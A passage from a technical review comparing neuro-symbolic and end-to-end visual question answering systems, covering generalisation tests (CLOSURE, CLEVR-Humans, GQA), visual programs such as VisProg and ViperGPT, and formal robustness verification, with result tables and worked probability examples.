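| FiLM | 59.96% → 55.95% | 71.47% → 53.51% | 62.96% → 46.68% |
| mDETR | 93.36% → 79.71% | 90.42% → 66.28% | 90.66% → 56.98% |
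| Concept Learner | 95.13% → 76.85% | 91.16% → 90.33% | 91.10% → 55.14% |
| NS-VQA | 95.19% → 73.11% | 92.80% → 92.67% | 92.53% → 71.32% |
| P-NSVQA | 96.76% → 79.81% | 95.72% → 95.43% | 95.25% → 79.74% |

When the vehicles gained textures and parts in different colours, NS-VQA lost 22 points and mDETR lost 14. Li and colleagues suggest that the simple operations in split systems process visual detail less well. Another possible reason is mDETR's pretraining, which NS-VQA's detector didn't have, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of the split. FiLM lost the least, but its accuracy was already low. Training NS-VQA on pictures with textures solved most of the problem, and it then scored above 92% at every level of visual difficulty.

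Split systems showed their clearest advantage when redundant wording was removed from questions. "What colour is the large bus behind the cyan car?" contains more than it needs if the picture has only one bus. A model trained on such questions can come to rely on the extra clues, and mDETR lost 24 points without them. In a split system, the shorter question becomes a shorter program. The advantage also appeared on GQA's photographs, where removing redundant operations lowered mDETR's accuracy by 14.56 points and NS-VQA's by 7.02. But mDETR had started from 61.67% and NS-VQA from 39.58%, so mDETR was still more accurate.

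For the third change, Li and colleagues made some shapes, colours and materials far more common than others in training, then reversed the frequencies in the test. The Concept Learner did slightly worse than mDETR, although its operations follow a program. NS-VQA did much better than either. One likely reason is that NS-VQA's image networks learn from labelled objects, while the Concept Learner learns its concepts from the answers and so picks up more of their bias.

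The fourth change altered which colours went with which vehicles. Oddly, after training on pictures with random combinations, NS-VQA fell from 92.80% to 78.74% on pictures where each vehicle had its own typical colours. Unfamiliar combinations can't be the cause, because the training pictures included all of them. When trained on typical colours and tested on random ones, NS-VQA lost no accuracy, so this test doesn't reproduce the CLEVR-CoGenT failure. With 21 vehicles and eight colours, colour is also a much poorer guide to shape than in CLEVR-CoGenT.

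Switching to a different collection of photographs lowered accuracy far more. Zhu, Thomason and Jia (2022), in *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems*, trained a split system on GQA and tested it on the photographs and human-written questions of the VQA dataset. Its accuracy fell from 78.6% to 52.0% on yes-or-no questions, which is about chance, and from 60.1% to 8.3% on open questions. LXMERT, an end-to-end model, fell from 90.6% to 86.4% on yes-or-no questions and from 81.8% to 78.7% on open questions.

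Zhu and colleagues checked 40 of the VQA questions by hand and found that the parser had translated more than three quarters of them correctly, and that fewer than a tenth needed an operation the system lacked. The problem was that about 80% of the programs referred to an object that wasn't in the scene graph, compared with about 5% on GQA. Sometimes the detector had missed the object, and sometimes it had used another word for it. A program that selects a "mattress" fails if the detector labelled the object a "bed", whereas an end-to-end model doesn't have to match the two words exactly.

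### Familiar operations in new combinations

An executor can run any valid program, even one that nobody has written before. In *CLOSURE*, Bahdanau, de Vries and colleagues (2019) tested whether the rest of a system is equally flexible. CLEVR questions often identify an object by a property it shares with another object, as in "another cube that is the same size as the brown cube". They also join descriptions with "and" or "or", but never when one of the descriptions is of this kind. CLOSURE contains such combinations that are missing from CLEVR, in seven groups of 3,600 test questions. One question is about the colour of an object that is left of the red cylinder and the same size as the red block.

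The table compares NS-VQA with MAC, the end-to-end model that nearly matched it on CLEVR. The last two columns show results after additional training on 36 examples from each group, which included answers but no programs.

| What is new in the question | NS-VQA | MAC | NS-VQA, 36 examples | MAC, 36 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "And" joins a match and a position | 33.3% | 63.7% | 51.2% | 93.0% |
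| "Or" joins a simple description and a match | 69.5% | 75.2% | 99.8% | 91.3% |
| "Or" joins a position and a match | 50.4% | 70.4% | 99.5% | 88.4% |
| Match with an object found by position | 98.3% | 99.0% | 100% | 99.0% |
| Position relative to an object found by a match | 97.3% | 76.8% | 99.9% | 95.6% |
| Comparison that uses a match | 96.1% | 65.3% | 100% | 80.7% |
| Comparison that uses a match and a position | 95.4% | 66.2% | 99.8% | 83.3% |

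Neither design was clearly better before the additional training. NS-VQA averaged 77% over the seven groups and MAC averaged 74%. NS-VQA did badly on all three groups with "and" or "or", while MAC had the most trouble with comparisons.

The parser was the only part of NS-VQA that Bahdanau and colleagues had to train, so the system's errors came from wrong programs. They trained it on all 700,000 CLEVR questions and their programs. A parser of this type chooses each operation according to what usually followed in training. In CLEVR, a description joined by "and" is always followed by operations about position, so the parser gives a very low probability to a "same size" step there, even though it handles that step well elsewhere. Parsers with the same design and training data also differed greatly on questions they had not seen. On the simpler "or" questions, the standard deviation between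 training runs was 28 points.

Fixed operations still have an advantage over learned ones. When Bahdanau and colleagues gave IEP's module network the correct programs, it scored only 45% to 65% on the three question groups with "and" or "or". Its modules had learned to work in the arrangements used in training and did worse in new ones. Bahdanau and colleagues designed a new type of module that raised these scores to between 86% and 92%, which is still below what exact code achieves with a correct program and scene.

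With 36 examples per group, NS-VQA nearly always learned the right programs, except when "and" joined a match and a position. REINFORCE can reward a correct program only after the parser samples it, and for those questions the parser gave the correct programs such low probability that it never sampled them. When Bahdanau and colleagues supplied the programs along with the examples, NS-VQA reached 100% on all seven groups. MAC didn't have this problem, because ordinary training adjusts an end-to-end model after every wrong answer, but it was less accurate than NS-VQA on most of the other groups.

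A split system's robustness also depends on its program language. Zhu and colleagues describe a dataset whose programs use a single operation, "choose name", for questions such as "Is the child sitting on a branch or a swing?" A parser can't produce an operation it never saw in training, and the split system scored 0% in their test on held-out "choose" questions. When they divided such operations into a general verb, "choose", and an argument, "name", both of which the parser had seen in other questions, accuracy rose to 46.2%. VisualBERT, an end-to-end model, scored 1.6%. On another held-out type, which asks whether several objects share an attribute, VisualBERT scored 71.2% and the split system 44.8%. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to a similarly worded question type in the training data that had a quite different program.

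### Questions in people's own words

People phrase questions in ways that templates don't. To build CLEVR-Humans, Johnson and colleagues showed crowd workers CLEVR images and asked them to write questions that a smart robot would find hard. Three other workers answered each question, and the team discarded any question that most of them got wrong. The answers also had to occur in CLEVR, and none of the questions needs common-sense knowledge.

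NS-VQA scored about 67% on these questions, after pretraining on CLEVR programs and further training on CLEVR-Humans questions and answers. That is more than 30 points below its CLEVR score, although the pictures are of the same kind. More CLEVR programs didn't help much:

| CLEVR programs used in pretraining | NS-VQA | IEP |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60.2% | 38.7% |
| 500 | 67.8% | 49.2% |
| 1,000 | 67.8% | 63.4% |
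| 18,000 | 67.0% | 66.6% |

The split helped NS-VQA learn from fewer programs, but IEP had almost caught up by the end. Some human questions also go beyond CLEVR's range, such as Bahdanau and colleagues' example, "Are all the balls small?" NS-VQA has no "all" operation, though it could count the balls and the small balls and check that the two numbers are equal. Its parser would have to find this method by trial and error.

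Small changes in wording can break a parser. Zhu and colleagues took yes-or-no questions about whether a set of photographs has "at least" some number of things, and replaced "at least" with either "no less than", which means the same, or "less than", which reverses the answer.

| Wording | VisualBERT | Split system | Split system with correct scene graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| "at least" | 87.6% | 75.1% | 99.1% |
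| "no less than" | 68.3% | 49.9% | 69.8% |
| "less than" | 21.1% | 52.3% | 64.0% |

Both designs did badly, for different reasons. The split system's parser often mistranslated the new phrase, whether or not the meaning had changed. VisualBERT mostly gave the same answer as before, which is why its score on reversed questions is so far below chance. The split system's parser improved quickly when retrained with five examples of the new wording, while VisualBERT learned slowly from the same number.

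Changing the object in a question hardly affected the split system. On a set of GQA questions altered in this way, its accuracy fell from 74.3% to 74.1%, while the accuracy of VinVL, the best end-to-end model, fell from 89.1% to 73.3%. The split system trailed VinVL by almost 15 points on the original questions but led by 0.8 points on the altered ones, so whether it is the better choice depends heavily on how often such questions come up.

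Large language models have since made parsing much less fragile. Their training text contains many ways of saying the same thing, and they can learn a program language from examples in the prompt. In *Coupling Large Language Models with Logic Programming for Robust and General Reasoning*, Yang, Ishay and Lee (2023) used one to translate sentences into facts for an answer-set solver. The same approach handled several text benchmarks and robot planning tasks without retraining.

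Bauer, Eiter and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Graph Question Answering with ASP and LLMs for Language Parsing*, applied the idea to questions about pictures of metro maps. They put 36 example translations in the prompt. GPT-4 translated 85% of 74 questions exactly right. Many of the 74 were rewordings, such as "Can I reach station A from station B without line change?" for "Are stations A and B on the same line?" GPT-4 also got 94% right on a second set of 324 questions written by 27 people. GPT-3.5 gave a usable translation for only about half of the first set and 45% of the second, often because it made up operations that the solver didn't support.

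Several newer models have come out since GPT-4, so current parsers are probably better than this. However, the 27 people wrote their questions by following instructions such as "Ask about the distance between Station A and Station B". The test therefore covers new wording for known operations, and gives little evidence about questions that need new operations. A better parser also wouldn't improve how the system reads images. Bauer and colleagues reached 73.0% on the images with a simple parser that covered all the dataset's templates. Supplying only the correct stations and connections raised this to 86.4%, supplying only the correct station names raised it to 75.4%, and supplying both raised it to 100%.

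### More objects under the same rule

Chen and colleagues test whether a VLM that learns a rule on pictures with few digits or objects can apply it to pictures with more. In the addition task, the model must add two handwritten numbers, shown one above the other. In another task, it must give the XOR of a row of handwritten 0s and 1s, which is true if the number of 1s is odd. In the shape-colour task, it must say whether all objects of the same shape have the same colour. The training pictures have three digits per number, three digits in the row or three objects, and the test pictures have up to seven.

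Their own system, VLC, uses a VLM only to recognise what is in the picture. A compiler turns the rule into a circuit, a fixed network of AND, OR and NOT operations, before VLC answers any questions. Suppose the VLM reads the two numbers as 640 and 280. VLC converts them to binary, 1010000000 and 0100011000, and feeds these bits to the addition circuit, which outputs 1110011000, or 920. A Python program with the same rule did about as well on the XOR task, so the benefit comes from applying the rule exactly, whether with a circuit or a program.

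The table compares the systems using the same VLM, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters. The fine-tuned VLM learned from pictures of three digits or objects, paired with answers. Prism passes the VLM's description of the picture to a language model, which works out the answer. In ViperGPT, a language model writes a program that calls other vision models. In the last column, VLC's VLM has learned to recognise concepts from labelled pictures of three digits or objects.

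| Task | Size | VLM alone | Fine-tuned VLM | Prism | ViperGPT | VLC | VLC, trained recognition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 3 | 26.99% | 79.65% | 50.22% | 19.71% | 54.62% | 86.46% |
| Addition | 5 | 6.95% | 2.53% | 46.21% | 1.92% | 57.79% | 68.32% |
| Addition | 7 | 1.85% | 1.35% | 30.69% | 0.04% | 52.06% | 53.07% |
| XOR | 3 | 71.73% | 99.83% | 51.06% | 85.66% | 97.37% | 99.80% |
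| XOR | 5 | 49.51% | 46.55% | 50.19% | 45.36% | 72.78% | 90.54% |
| XOR | 7 | 50.05% | 51.95% | 50.53% | 42.74% | 60.31% | 83.77% |
| Shape-colour | 3 | 65.05% | 99.97% | 58.30% | 96.56% | 95.97% | 100.00% |
| Shape-colour | 5 | 62.11% | 64.28% | 55.06% | 91.18% | 89.97% | 99.22% |
| Shape-colour | 7 | 66.60% | 57.76% | 56.35% | 84.70% | 92.21% | 97.37% |

Fine-tuning on answers worked very well at the training size but failed at larger ones. When the numbers grew from three digits to five, accuracy on addition fell from 79.65% to 2.53%, below its level before fine-tuning. Accuracy on XOR fell from almost 100% to chance. The model had evidently learned something that works for three digits rather than the general rule. With the same increase in digits, VLC's accuracy on addition rose from 54.62% to 57.79%.

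Training carried over much better when the VLM learned to recognise concepts. On XOR, where the VLM had trained only on rows of three digits, the share of pictures with every digit read correctly rose from 64.50% to 88.39% at five digits and from 48.76% to 74.90% at seven. Reading a digit is much the same task in a row of seven as in a row of three, but calculating the XOR of seven digits takes more steps than calculating the XOR of three.

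Prism and ViperGPT also separate perception from reasoning, but neither was reliable across the tasks. Prism's concept accuracy on addition was about the same as VLC's, so its lower scores came from the language model's arithmetic errors. ViperGPT's programs were correct, but on addition its object detector couldn't pick out the individual digits. A split system can therefore fail in either perception or reasoning, and an exact rule fixes only the reasoning errors.

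VLC's scores fell too, from 97.37% to 60.31% on XOR before the recognition training. They barely fell on the shape-colour task, partly because wrong labels often didn't change the answer. With seven objects, the VLM labelled every object correctly in only 62.43% of pictures, yet 92.21% of the answers were right. The circuit always answers correctly when every label is correct, so about 79% of the mislabelled pictures still led to the right answer. The same calculation gives about 23% for XOR with seven digits and none for addition. When the right answer is "no", a crowded picture may contain several pairs of objects with the same shape and different colours, and a single misreading is unlikely to hide all of them.

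Fine-tuning doesn't always fail. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment with another VLM, the 8-billion-parameter InternVL3.5. After fine-tuning on three objects, it scored 97.67% on the shape-colour task with seven objects, against 97.97% for VLC. On addition, its score fell from 92.67% with three digits to 13.47% with seven, while VLC's fell from 85.90% to 78.70%. On XOR, it again fell to about chance. Whether an end-to-end model learns a rule that carries over seems to depend on both the rule and the model.

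As the VLM grew from 3 to 32 billion parameters, it recognised concepts better in all three tasks and gave better direct answers on addition and the shape-colour task. However, the accuracy of its direct answers on XOR with five digits stayed at about 50%. Giving Prism a larger language model raised its accuracy on five-digit XOR by only about two points.

These models are small by current standards, and the prompt told Prism's language model to output only its answer. XOR is easy to compute one digit at a time but hard to guess in a single step, so a model that can write out its steps may do much better. The fine-tuned VLM also didn't get the five examples that VLC and the untrained VLM had in their prompts. The experiment is good evidence that training on answers doesn't always teach a rule, but we can't infer much from it about what the best current models can do.

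VLC also needs someone to supply the rules. Chen and colleagues tried having a 7-billion-parameter language model write them as formulas from an English description. For three digits or objects, its valid formulas agreed with the correct rule on 80% of possible inputs for XOR, 45% for the shape-colour task (about as good as a coin flip) and 0.5% for addition. Higuera Ruiz and colleagues found that larger models can write much longer sets of rules correctly, so this may be the easiest of VLC's limits to overcome, although each new rule still needs its own circuit.

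### Altered images and proofs of robustness

Chen and colleagues also changed how the objects look without changing their number. Mild changes had little effect on either design. The fine-tuned Qwen model and VLC with trained recognition both stayed above 99% when the digits in the XOR task were turned red or rotated by 10 degrees. On the shape-colour task, colours absent from training reduced the fine-tuned model's accuracy from 99.97% to 79.83%, while VLC scored 98.11%. The rule depends only on whether two colours are the same, so VLC can handle a colour that never appeared in training, provided the VLM can name it. The gap was smaller with unfamiliar shapes, where the fine-tuned model scored 72.88% and VLC scored 80.62%. ViperGPT fell to about 50% with both unfamiliar colours and unfamiliar shapes.

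*Visual Robustness Benchmark for Visual Question Answering (VQA)*, from 2024, measures the effects of blur, sensor noise and similar image damage by testing six VQA models on 14 kinds of corruption. The same tests could be run on a split system, whose design suggests one way it might fail. In NS-VQA, noise could lower the detector's confidence in a box below the cut-off, which would remove the object from the table even if the detector had labelled it correctly.

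An attacker can cause more errors than random noise does by choosing the pixel changes most likely to alter the answer. Testing can't rule out such an attack, because there are too many possible changes to try. Formal verification tries to prove that no change below a given size alters the result. Manginas, Manginas and colleagues (2025), in *A Scalable Approach to Probabilistic Neuro-Symbolic Verification*, apply this method to a neural network and a set of rules together.

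Their driving example has two networks that look at the same dashcam image. One estimates the probability of a red light and of a car in front, and the other the probabilities of braking and accelerating, which add up to 1. The rules require the car to brake if there is a red light or a car in front. Treating the estimates as independent, the probability that the decision obeys the rules is

P(brake) + P(accelerate) × (1 − P(red light)) × (1 − P(car in front))

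If the probabilities are 0.7 for braking, 0.6 for a red light and 0.8 for a car in front, the result is 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.724. The result counts as safe under this method if it stays above 0.5.

To prove this, the method replaces each number with a range. It lets every pixel vary by up to ε in either direction and calculates the lowest and highest values that each layer of the networks could then produce. Suppose this gives 0.6 to 0.8 for braking, 0.2 to 0.4 for accelerating, 0.5 to 0.7 for a red light and 0.7 to 0.9 for a car in front. The result is then at least 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.606, so no change of up to ε per pixel can bring it below 0.5.

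The true minimum is slightly higher, at 0.612, because the values for braking and accelerating must add up to 1 and so can't both be at their lowest. The method ignores such connections to save time. Its proofs are still valid, but it will fail to prove that some safe images are safe. Calculating the exact range is much harder, because the extremes occur when every input to the rules is at one end of its range, and n inputs can give 2ⁿ combinations to check. The exact problem is NP-hard even after a compiler has simplified the rules.

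Manginas and colleagues first tested this on sums of handwritten digits, with a network that reads 98% of single digits correctly. For ε = 0.001, they proved the answer robust for 90.60% of sums of two digits, 86.11% with three, 81.21% with four and 76.67% with five. These figures are roughly what we would expect if about 95% of single digits pass the robustness check and a sum passes only when all its digits do. An exact calculation for the rules raised the five-digit figure only to 78.31%. With ε = 0.01, the exact version didn't finish any sum of five digits within 72 hours.

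On real dashcam images, the proofs soon ran out as ε grew:

| ε | Images with a proof |
|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 96.82% |
| 0.00005 | 92.68% |
| 0.0001 | 82.64% |
| 0.0005 | 6.21% |
| 0.001 | 0% |

The last row means only that the method couldn't rule out an attack, not that one exists for every image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual, every ε in the table is smaller than the smallest change an ordinary 8-bit image can store, which is about 0.004. Manginas and colleagues expect that networks trained to be easy to verify would allow much larger values. The rules are a small part of the calculation here, and most of the looseness comes from the networks.

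The driving proof covers only whether the networks' outputs obey the rules, and both outputs can be wrong and still obey them. If one network misses a red light and the other outputs "accelerate", the outputs are consistent with the rules, and the method could certify the image as robust.

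## Does the split work on real photographs?

A detector trained for CLEVR classifies objects into 96 kinds, and CLEVR's questions are only about those objects. No such fixed list covers everything in photographs. GQA has 1,878 possible answers, as Eiter and colleagues note, but people can ask about many things outside its vocabulary. The same kinds of programs and rules still work, but supplying them with the right symbols is much harder.

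### What photographs change

With an open vocabulary, the detector and the question can use different words for the same thing, like "bed" and "mattress" in the previous section. Many attributes are also vague. People may disagree about whether a bench is old, and a photograph may not show whether a chair is plastic, whereas the software that generates CLEVR scenes sets each cylinder's material to metal or rubber.

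Relations are also harder to identify in photographs. In CLEVR, the objects' coordinates determine whether one is left of or behind another. In a photograph, the box around a helmet can overlap the box around a man whether he is wearing the helmet or holding it, so coordinates can't distinguish wearing from holding.

A scene representation can also leave out the very detail that a question asks about. Suppose two photographs each show a bench to the left of a tree. The bench is old in one and new in the other, but the vision stage records only names, colours, materials and positions. Both photographs then produce the same table:

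| Object | Colour | Material | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| bench | brown | wood | left |
| tree | green | – | right |

The right answer to "Is the bench old?" is "yes" for one photograph and "no" for the other. The solver receives identical input both times, so it gives the same answer and gets at least one wrong. Improving the solver cannot fix this. An end-to-end model still has the pixels, so it may be able to tell the benches apart.

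Adding a column for age would make this question answerable, but the next question might be whether the bench is wet. Recording everything in advance is impractical because even 25 objects form 600 ordered pairs, and each pair would need a score for every relation in the vocabulary.

### How much can perception alone answer?

In 2020, Amizadeh and colleagues built a system to measure how much of GQA's difficulty comes from perception. It uses first-order logic, a formal language that can express "there is" and "for every". "Is there a dog on a sofa?" becomes "there are an X and a Y such that X is a dog, Y is a sofa and X is on Y". A neural network estimates the probability that each of these statements is true of each object or pair of objects, and fixed formulas combine the estimates:

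| Statement | Probability |
|---|---|
| not A | 1 − a |
| A and B | a × b |
| A is true of every object | a₁ × a₂ × … × aₙ |
| A is true of at least one object | 1 − (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)…(1 − aₙ) |

Suppose a photograph has one possible dog, with probability 0.8, and two possible sofas, with probabilities 0.9 and 0.2. The network gives the dog a 0.7 chance of being on the first sofa and a 0.5 chance of being on the second. If the dog is there, the probability that it is on a sofa is 1 − (1 − 0.9 × 0.7)(1 − 0.2 × 0.5), or about 0.67. Multiplying by 0.8 gives a 0.53 probability that the photograph shows a dog on a sofa, so with a threshold of 0.5 the system answers "yes". For an open question, such as what colour a chair is, the system calculates a probability for each plausible answer and picks the most probable one.

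The formulas are differentiable, so training can trace a wrong answer back to the estimates that caused it. Amizadeh and colleagues trained the network this way on GQA's answers, using GQA's own programs and visual features from a standard detector. The logic has no learned parameters, so its accuracy depends on how much information the network can extract from those features.

The system correctly answered 65.08% of the yes-or-no questions and 42.73% of the open ones, or 51.86% overall. The same logic had scored 96% with human-annotated scene graphs. The team inspected the other 4% by hand and found an error in the scene graph or the program for almost all of those questions. Perception therefore accounts for nearly all of the 44-point gap.

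Amizadeh and colleagues then tested two end-to-end models on the same visual features, MAC and the pretrained LXMERT. They reported separate results for questions that the logic had answered correctly and questions it had got wrong:

| Model | All questions | Logic was right | Logic was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAC | 55.37% | 76.30% | 30.54% |
| LXMERT | 61.07% | 82.13% | 38.43% |

They attribute the results in the last column to reasoning that makes up for weak perception. Some of that success must be luck or knowledge of what is usual, because LXMERT correctly answered 63.02% of the yes-or-no questions in that group but only 25.27% of the open ones. LXMERT also failed on 18% of the questions that the logic could answer. The two systems made different mistakes, and someone who always knew which one to trust would have been right about 70% of the time.

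The team also tried to give the logic some of this ability by adding a small network that adjusts the probabilities after each step, depending on the question. If the detector often misses "broken", for example, the network can learn to raise weak scores when a question mentions a broken chair, though it hardly changes a score near zero. With a trained question parser, this raised accuracy from 51.45% to 54.76%. All the gain came from yes-or-no questions, and the system also began to miss some that it had answered correctly before.

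### Looking only for what the question needs

GS-VQA, which Eiter, Hadl and colleagues (2025) present in *Explainable Zero-Shot Visual Question Answering via Logic-Based Reasoning*, reads the question before it looks at the picture. It is a zero-shot system, meaning that none of its networks train on GQA. It works in five steps:

1. GPT-4o translates the question into a program, from which the system lists the relevant kinds of object, attributes and relations.
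2. OWL-ViT, a detector that can search for objects named in text, looks for the listed kinds of object.
3. CLIP, a model that scores how well a caption fits an image, chooses attributes by comparing captions such as "a red car" and "a blue car".
4. The system works out relations from the objects' positions or from more CLIP captions.
5. An answer-set solver applies a fixed set of rules to the program and the resulting scene graph.

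If a question mentions an old bench, "old" goes on the list and CLIP has to determine whether it applies. The vocabulary is no longer closed, but the accuracy of the answer depends on the accuracy of CLIP.

In the paper's extended abstract, Eiter and colleagues give an example of what can still go wrong. The question is "What is the person in front of?", and the scene graph has a person in front of both a glove and the sky. The solver correctly derives "glove" and "sky", but GQA accepts only "sky". Both answers may be literally true, but the questioner presumably wants the background, and the scene graph doesn't contain that information.

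This question is also difficult because it doesn't name the object to look for, so the detector has to search for everything. An earlier version of the system, described in Hadl's thesis *GS-VQA* (2023), got only 8.59% of such questions right. They were also slow to answer. The median question took 0.7 seconds on a desktop computer, but 266 took more than four seconds, and all of those required a search through every kind of object or every attribute. Another drawback of tailoring the scene graph to the question is that a new question about the same picture usually needs a new graph, whereas NS-VQA can answer many questions from one table.

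These are the GQA results for both versions:

| Version | Source of the programs | Questions | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | GQA | 12,421 | 39.50% |
| 2023, spatial relations from box positions | GQA | 12,421 | 40.55% |
| 2023, CLIP retrained on GQA | GQA | 12,421 | 41.46% |
| 2025 | GPT-4o | 500 | 36.2% |

The best zero-shot system Hadl knew of in 2023, CodeVQA, scored 49.00%. GS-VQA's lower score in 2025 doesn't mean the system got worse, because the 2023 version started from GQA's own programs, while the 2025 version had to translate each question. A sample of 500 also has a margin of error of about four points.

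GPT-4o translated 84.4% of the questions correctly. The system answered at most about 43% of those correctly, which is the figure if it got every mistranslated question wrong. The rules give correct answers when their inputs are correct, so most of the remaining errors must come from the vision models or the scoring.

Hadl's breakdown by question type also points to vision as a source of error. Accuracy was 55.52% on questions that asked whether something was in the picture, little better than chance. Using coordinates raised accuracy from 49.76% to 66.35% on questions that offered a choice between two relations that coordinates can settle, such as left or right. Overall accuracy rose by only a point, because many questions don't involve such relations and others fail at a different step.

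Strict scoring explains some of the errors. GQA accepts one answer per question, so "purse" is wrong if the annotator wrote "handbag". Hadl used a language model to compare meanings and estimated that 602 of the wrong answers were close enough for a person to accept. Counting them as correct would raise the 2023 score to about 44%, but looser scoring would raise other systems' scores too.

An ordinary VLM does much better. In *Enhancing Visual Programming for Visual Reasoning via Probabilistic Graphs*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that InternVL1.5, with 2 billion parameters, scored 63.2% when it answered GQA's questions directly. The comparison may overstate its advantage, because general VLMs often train on GQA's public training questions. But InternVL1.5 dates from 2024 and is very small by current standards, so the best VLMs of late 2026 probably score higher.

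### Programs that call vision models

Another way to avoid the closed vocabulary is to skip the scene representation and let the program query the picture as it runs. *Visual Programming* (Gupta and Kembhavi, 2022) introduces VisProg, which gives the language model GPT-3 a few example questions with their programs and has it write a program for each new question. GPT-3 does not receive the picture. The program calls ready-made modules, some neural networks and some ordinary code.

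Here is an invented program in the same style for "What colour is the mug to the left of the laptop?"

| Step | What it does | What carries it out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | finds the laptop | object detector |
| 2 | crops the picture to the area left of the laptop | ordinary code |
| 3 | finds the mug in that area | object detector |
| 4 | crops the picture to the mug | ordinary code |
| 5 | answers "What colour is the mug?" | VQA model |

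The order of the steps, the crops, the counts and the comparisons are all symbolic. Step 5 isn't, because there VisProg passes a smaller question to ViLT, an end-to-end VQA model. The vocabulary is therefore as open as ViLT's. If the question had been whether the mug was chipped, VisProg could have passed that to ViLT in step 5 without anyone having listed "chipped" in advance.

*ViperGPT* (Surís, Menon and Vondrick, 2023) extends the idea to ordinary Python code. It gives the code-writing model Codex a description of the available functions but not their code. The functions call an object detector, a model that matches images with text, a depth estimator, the VQA model BLIP-2 and GPT-3. For "How many muffins can each kid have for it to be fair?", the program finds eight muffins and two children and divides eight by two. Python does the division exactly, but the result still depends on the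 detector finding every muffin. In another example, the program looks for an alcohol-free drink by using BLIP-2 to identify each drink and GPT-3 to determine whether it contains alcohol. The only symbolic parts are the loop over the drinks and a check for the word "no" in GPT-3's output.

Both systems scored slightly higher on GQA than their VQA models did alone. VisProg reached 50.5% on a subset of the questions, compared with 47.8% for ViLT, but only with a majority vote over five runs. A single run with randomly chosen examples scored 48.2%. ViperGPT scored 48.1%, compared with 44.7% for BLIP-2.

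ViperGPT's gain depended partly on tuning for each dataset. Khandelwal, Pavlick and Sun (2023), in *Analyzing Modular Approaches for Visual Question Decomposition*, note that Surís and colleagues chose different functions for different benchmarks. When Khandelwal and colleagues gave ViperGPT all of its image functions on every benchmark, it scored 44.0% on GQA, compared with 41.9% for BLIP-2 in their setup. It did worse than BLIP-2 on OK-VQA, whose questions need outside knowledge.

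They also removed parts of ViperGPT to measure how much each contributed. Without BLIP-2, it scored 31.8% on GQA. With BLIP-2 as the only vision model and three example programs, it scored 39.0%, so the end-to-end model inside the program accounted for much of its accuracy. Under more lenient scoring, in which a language model judged whether each answer was acceptable, the differences narrowed, and BLIP-2 and the full ViperGPT were only 1.5 points apart.

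Results for the same system also vary with the setup. *VIRO* (2026) lists 37.9% for ViperGPT's official code with GPT-3.5 writing the programs, about ten points below the original figure. The VIRO system, which uses CLIP to check what the detector finds, scored 45.4% with the same models. Differences of two or three points between such systems are therefore weak evidence that one design is better.

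### Where visual programs go wrong

In 2022, wrong programs were VisProg's largest source of error on GQA, appearing in 16% of the roughly 100 questions that Gupta and Kembhavi inspected. By December 2025, Wan and colleagues found very few wrong programs when they used a newer language model, DeepSeek-V3, to write them. They inspected 100 examples from each of three datasets, including GQA. Most errors came from the vision models, and some answers were marked wrong only because they didn't match the expected wording.

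In one GQA example, the question was whether there was a laptop or a chair made of plastic. The program correctly found both objects and queried the VQA model about each. For the laptop, the model gave "no" a probability of 0.69 and "yes" 0.30, so the program recorded "no" and the final answer was wrong.

Wan and colleagues' remedy trains the vision models on GQA's final answers. Ordinary training can't work backwards through a VisProg program, because each step keeps only its top choice. During training, their method keeps the probabilities instead. If the detector proposes several boxes for an object, the probability of an answer a is

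P(a) = Σ_k P(box k) × P(a | crop k)

Suppose the detector gives two boxes probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the VQA model gives "yes" a probability of 0.2 for the first crop and 0.9 for the second. The overall probability of "yes" is (0.6 × 0.2) + (0.4 × 0.9) = 0.48. Formulas like those in differentiable first-order logic then combine the results for "and", "or" and "not". If the final answer is wrong, training can adjust both the detector and the VQA model. After training, the system runs its programs normally.

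With BLIP as the VQA model, the method raised VisProg's GQA accuracy from 51.0% to 54.7%. The method probably carries some risk of reasoning shortcuts, since nobody checks the intermediate answers during training. Consistent with this concern, accuracy still rose to 53.6% when the team deliberately corrupted half of the training programs, for example by replacing the inputs to some modules. Some of the gain may therefore come from learning what answers GQA expects. But the vision models also learned something more general, because after training on GQA, VisProg with InternVL1.5 improved from 40.6% to 44.7% on Open Images, a different set of photographs and questions. Training InternVL1.5 directly on GQA raised its own Open Images score less, from 41.0% to 42.7%.

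On GQA itself, however, the program held InternVL1.5 back. The table compares VQA models alone and inside a program:

| VQA model | Program system | Model alone | Inside the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViLT | VisProg, best of three setups | 47.8% | 50.5% |
| BLIP-2 | ViperGPT, original test | 44.7% | 48.1% |
| BLIP-2 | ViperGPT, all image functions | 41.9% | 44.0% |
| InternVL1.5 | VisProg | 63.2% | 56.3% |
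| InternVL1.5, trained on GQA | VisProg | 64.6% | 58.0% |

The older VQA models gained two or three points from the program, while InternVL1.5 lost about seven. One likely reason is that a stronger model can answer most GQA questions directly, while a program adds opportunities for error. If the detector picks the wrong box, the VQA model gets the wrong crop, and even a correct crop removes surroundings that might have helped. Replacing both of VisProg's vision models with newer ones didn't help either. It scored 56.2% with them before any training with the new method. A better module improves the system only if it is better at its small task in the program.

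### Soft programs

*NePTune* (Kamali and Kordjamshidi, 2025) keeps the uncertainty while the program runs. A language model writes a Python program and lists the objects to look for. A detector finds candidates, and the system draws a red box around each one and asks a VLM a yes-or-no question, such as "Is the object in the red bounding box brown?" The score is the probability of "yes" relative to "no". For relations, the system draws a second box in green.

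The program combines these scores much as the Neuro-Symbolic Concept Learner does, so "there is" takes the highest score and "count" adds the scores up. Unlike the Concept Learner, NePTune needs no training for a new concept, because any yes-or-no question can serve as a concept. It can also use Python's loops and conditions.

Soft scores avoid early mistakes that can't be undone, but they give up some exactness. Suppose a photograph has ten objects, and the VLM gives each one a 0.1 chance of being a cat. The score for "there is a cat" is 0.1, which means "no", but the count of cats is 1.0. Ordinary counting can't produce this contradiction, because "there is a cat" is true exactly when the count is at least one. For the same ten objects, the formulas in differentiable first-order logic would give "there is a cat" a probability of 0.65.

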